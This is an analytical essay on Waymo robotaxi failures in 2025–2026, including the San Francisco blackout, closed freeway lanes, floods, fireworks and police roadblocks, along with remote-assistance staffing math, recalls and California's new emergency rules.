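Some competitors use a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues that such a network cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Still, its design means that imitation is only one possible cause of a car's mistakes.

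Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled the cars, which for a robotaxi usually means changing the software. In its recall notice to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo pointed to features its engineers had designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software change may not have worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated the cars.

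### The December blackout

The San Francisco outage began with a fire at an electrical substation and left about 30 percent of the city without power. At a dark traffic light, drivers should treat the intersection as a four-way stop and go in the order they arrived. In practice they also watch who is edging forward or waving someone else on.

Waymo had designed its cars to follow the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the staff fell behind because of a "concentrated spike" in requests, and some cars stayed stopped until someone answered.

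During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two stops per car. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

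The city's dispatchers had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo kept the service running at first because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and suspended it after the outage outlasted the power company's estimates. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

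These cars had encountered dark signals before and usually crossed them correctly, but never had so many encountered them at the same time. In a small outage, a car could request help and wait when its software was uncertain without doing much harm, but on December 20 that response was often wrong.

### How many people it takes to answer

As a simplified example of how quickly the need for staff can grow, suppose 800 cars each meet 10 dark signals an hour, and each request for help takes one minute of an operator's time. If the cars ask for help in 5 percent of these 8,000 encounters, they create 400 minutes of work an hour, which about 7 operators can handle. If they ask in 50 percent, Waymo needs about 67 operators.

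With fewer operators, the line does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At the 50 percent rate, a car drives for about 12 minutes between requests. With 50 operators, it would then stand still for about 4 minutes, counting the minute with the operator, so 200 of the 800 cars would be standing at any moment. With 20 operators, it would stand for 28 minutes, and 560 cars would be standing. (These are averages. Real requests come in bunches, which makes some of the waits longer.)

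Two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio can work in normal traffic because the cars need help at different times. At the 50 percent rate, a blackout in one city would occupy nearly all of the staff.

However, the example assumes many more dark signals than the cars met. The 800 cars crossed dark signals 7,000 times in 11 hours, which is less than once per car per hour. Even if they had asked for help every time and each answer had taken a minute, they would have kept only 11 operators busy on average. If staffing was similar in December, the average load cannot explain the delays. The requests must have been heavily bunched, or each must have taken much longer than a minute, or only a small part of the staff was answering them.

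Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo may have managed the requests badly. He had noticed that companies in the industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overwhelmed. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. If car A cannot move until car B does, operators should answer B first, but a system that treats every car separately may not account for this.

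Smith also said the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's remote staff answer the cars' questions but do not drive them, and a car's software can reject an answer, so a car can still block the road after staff respond to its request. In February 2026, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

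The rule for deferring compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking, and it accounts for the chance that help comes in time. That chance is roughly fixed for a single robot. In a fleet, each car that asks makes a timely answer less likely for the others, so asking can be the wrong choice when 800 cars do it, even if it would be right for one car alone.

### When stopping is the hazard

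Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He attributed the problems during the blackout to an "operational management failure" rather than to the cars' software. This seems right about the dark signals, but the software also determined where the cars waited.

"Minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He would classify a car as Level 4, meaning it can handle its own failures, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks a more accurate label may be Level 3, meaning it still depends on a person to take over.

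When the captain ordered his crew out of the house with the basement fire, leaving was the right fallback whatever was causing the heat. A robotaxi's fallback is to stop, and how well that works depends on where it stops. Stopping on an empty side street causes a delay of a few minutes, but stopping in an intersection can hold up an ambulance.

After the blackout, Waymo added a way to notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that the cars don't need to send a request at each dark signal. It also told the city that it had trained more of its hotline staff and begun to sort operational problems by urgency. The fleet message should help in the next blackout if someone at Waymo recognizes the outage and the cars can receive the message. Smith points out that a power failure could also cut wireless communications. The cars would then get neither the message nor remote help.

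### Going when they should have stopped

Most failures that led to recalls in 2026 were of the other kind, in which a car kept going when it should have stopped or stayed behind. The table lists both kinds, with the cues a human driver would probably use.

| What happened | Cue for a human driver | Error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: cars waited at dark signals | Whose turn it is, and who is waving or edging forward | Stopped wrongly |
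| April: a car drove into a flooded road | How high the water is on curbs, signs and other cars | Acted wrongly |
| April to November: cars entered closed freeway lanes | Closure signs, a row of cones, a lane without traffic | Acted wrongly |
| July 4: cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show | The date, the crowds and the charge left in the battery | Stopped wrongly |
| July 4: cars drove over lit fireworks | Sparks, and people backing away | Acted wrongly |
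| November: a car tried to pass a police roadblock | A police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on | Acted wrongly |
| November recall: a car did not stay stopped for an officer | The officer's last signal | Acted wrongly |
| November: cars got stuck on flooded streets | The forecast, and whether cars ahead are getting through | Stopped wrongly |

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after the July 4 fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. Gridlock traps human drivers too, but someone who knew about the fireworks could have charged the car first or avoided the area. Once a robotaxi was in the traffic with a low battery, nothing it could detect on the street could have helped it much.

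At least two other Waymos drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one of the cars caught fire. A small object in the road is often safe to drive over, so a firework's size and position don't reliably show that it is dangerous. A human driver would notice the sparks and understand the danger.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but drove on. Training mostly on puddles could explain the mistake, because slowing down would have been the right response in nearly every example. Waymo has not given this explanation, however, and a badly set rule could have had the same effect.

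Waymo recalled 3,791 cars but had no final fix when it filed the recall notice. In the meantime, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

On November 18, a storm flooded slower streets in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. Stopping in front of deep water is sensible, but a human driver would normally back up or turn around instead of blocking the street. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended rides on November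 23, before the next storm arrived.

Keeping the cars at the depot is a better fallback than stopping them in the street, and it does not require the software to judge how deep the water is. But it works only for dangers that people can foresee, such as a storm or a fireworks show, and not for a substation fire.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway work zones, even though these are common in the United States and engineers had every reason to expect them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started near where the lanes were merging.

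Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the software did not recognize the zone, it needed more examples of cones and signs. If it recognized the zone but steered into it to avoid something else, more examples of cones might not have helped, because the mistake was in how it weighed the dangers. Human drivers treat a row of cones as a boundary even where a car would fit through the gaps, but a planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid could drive between them.

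The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo changed the software to recognize work zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made more remote help available to cars that had entered a zone. By June 25, Waymo had begun driving on freeways again.

The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. By these dates, the last three happened after another software update, which *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) dates to November 6. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to November 5, so it is not certain how many came after the update. Waymo reported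 no collisions or injuries.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market. On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes, which covered 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, it was still working on a remedy.

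Waymo's repairs resemble DAgger, since the company collects situations that its own cars get into and trains on better responses. But the next work zone may have different cones, signs and merging lanes. The problem returned after two updates, which suggests that Waymo had taught the cars to handle particular layouts but had not given them a reliable general rule about closed lanes. The recall notices contain too little detail to confirm this.

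### Police in the road

The DMV's decision also followed an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where the highway patrol was running a rolling roadblock. In this maneuver, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris ahead. A Waymo tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

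In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by his first rolling roadblock after moving to California, when a police car swerved ahead of him with its lights on. He did not know what the maneuver was for, but he could infer that the officer wanted everyone to stay back, so he slowed down and stayed behind the car. One driver's memory is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it is a good example of an ordinary person handling a new situation correctly by asking what someone else is trying to do.

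A camera can easily record a police car weaving across a freeway, but a model that imitates drivers may still try to pass it, because recordings of ordinary driving mostly show people passing slow vehicles when there is room. A general-purpose model that has learned from text and video what a roadblock is might do better than one trained only on driving, and Waymo uses its vision-language model for such scenes. No public information explains why that model did not prevent the attempt on Highway 280.

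The second recall of November 19 concerned intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, before it filed the notice.

In August, Waymo had said that its vision-language model helps with police hand signals, for example. In this case, however, the car had apparently understood the signal. A driver told to wait keeps waiting when a truck passes in front of the officer, because the instruction still applies. To do the same, a policy has to remember the signal after the officer disappears from the image.

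After the blackout, Waymo made its cars request remote help less often and proceed more decisively at dark signals, but after the work-zone failures it made them slow down and gave them more access to remote help. No single level of caution would have prevented both problems, because a car that stopped whenever it was uncertain would have stopped at even more of the dark signals, and a less cautious one would have driven further into the work zones.

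### The record in ordinary driving

Waymo's cars have a very good safety record overall. By the end of 2025 they had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and more than 80 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone or set off an airbag. A company representative put the reduction in serious crashes at 88 percent in San Francisco alone, and by September 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent overall.

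These are Waymo's own figures, and the comparison depends on how the company estimates what human drivers would have done. Its cars have also hurt people, and federal investigators are examining a January 2026 collision in which one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Even so, a reduction this large over so many miles is hard to dismiss.

The failures in this section barely affect that record. Eleven entries into closed lanes in about six weeks are few for a fleet that was already driving more than four million miles a week in February. None of them caused a crash, so they don't count in the crash figures, and neither does an ambulance's 40-minute wait. Nearly all driving is ordinary, so crash rates mostly measure ordinary driving and are little help in predicting how a car will behave the first time it meets a rolling roadblock.

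The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Waymo's cars run closely related software, so when one misjudges a scene, the next to arrive may do the same. Five cars passed the closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven drove between the cones in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but for different reasons and at different times. The fleet's uniformity could become an advantage if the first car's mistake immediately triggered a warning to the others.

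The same record is also a reason to keep the cars on the road. If Waymo's estimates are roughly right, a passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi because of a freeway ban is more likely to be in a serious crash. Regulators have to weigh this risk against the danger to road workers, who did not choose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi.

### California's rules for emergencies

On July 1, 2026, new rules took effect in California that address some of what went wrong in the blackout. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* summarizes them:

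- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- They must clear their cars from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave.
- Police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.
- Companies must report incidents to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases.

Repeated or severe violations can lead to penalties, up to the loss of the company's permit.

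The 30-second limit applies to the hotline on which a San Francisco dispatcher had waited 53 minutes, but not to requests from the cars themselves, so a company could answer every firefighter on time and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for an operator. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about their remote staff in early 2026, argues that cars without a human driver need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car or when it would have more capacity.

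The two-minute limit will be hardest to meet in the emergencies where it matters most. To clear a street, Waymo needs a working connection to each car, a person free to handle the car, and a clear path for it to leave. On December 20, other Waymos boxed in some of the cars.
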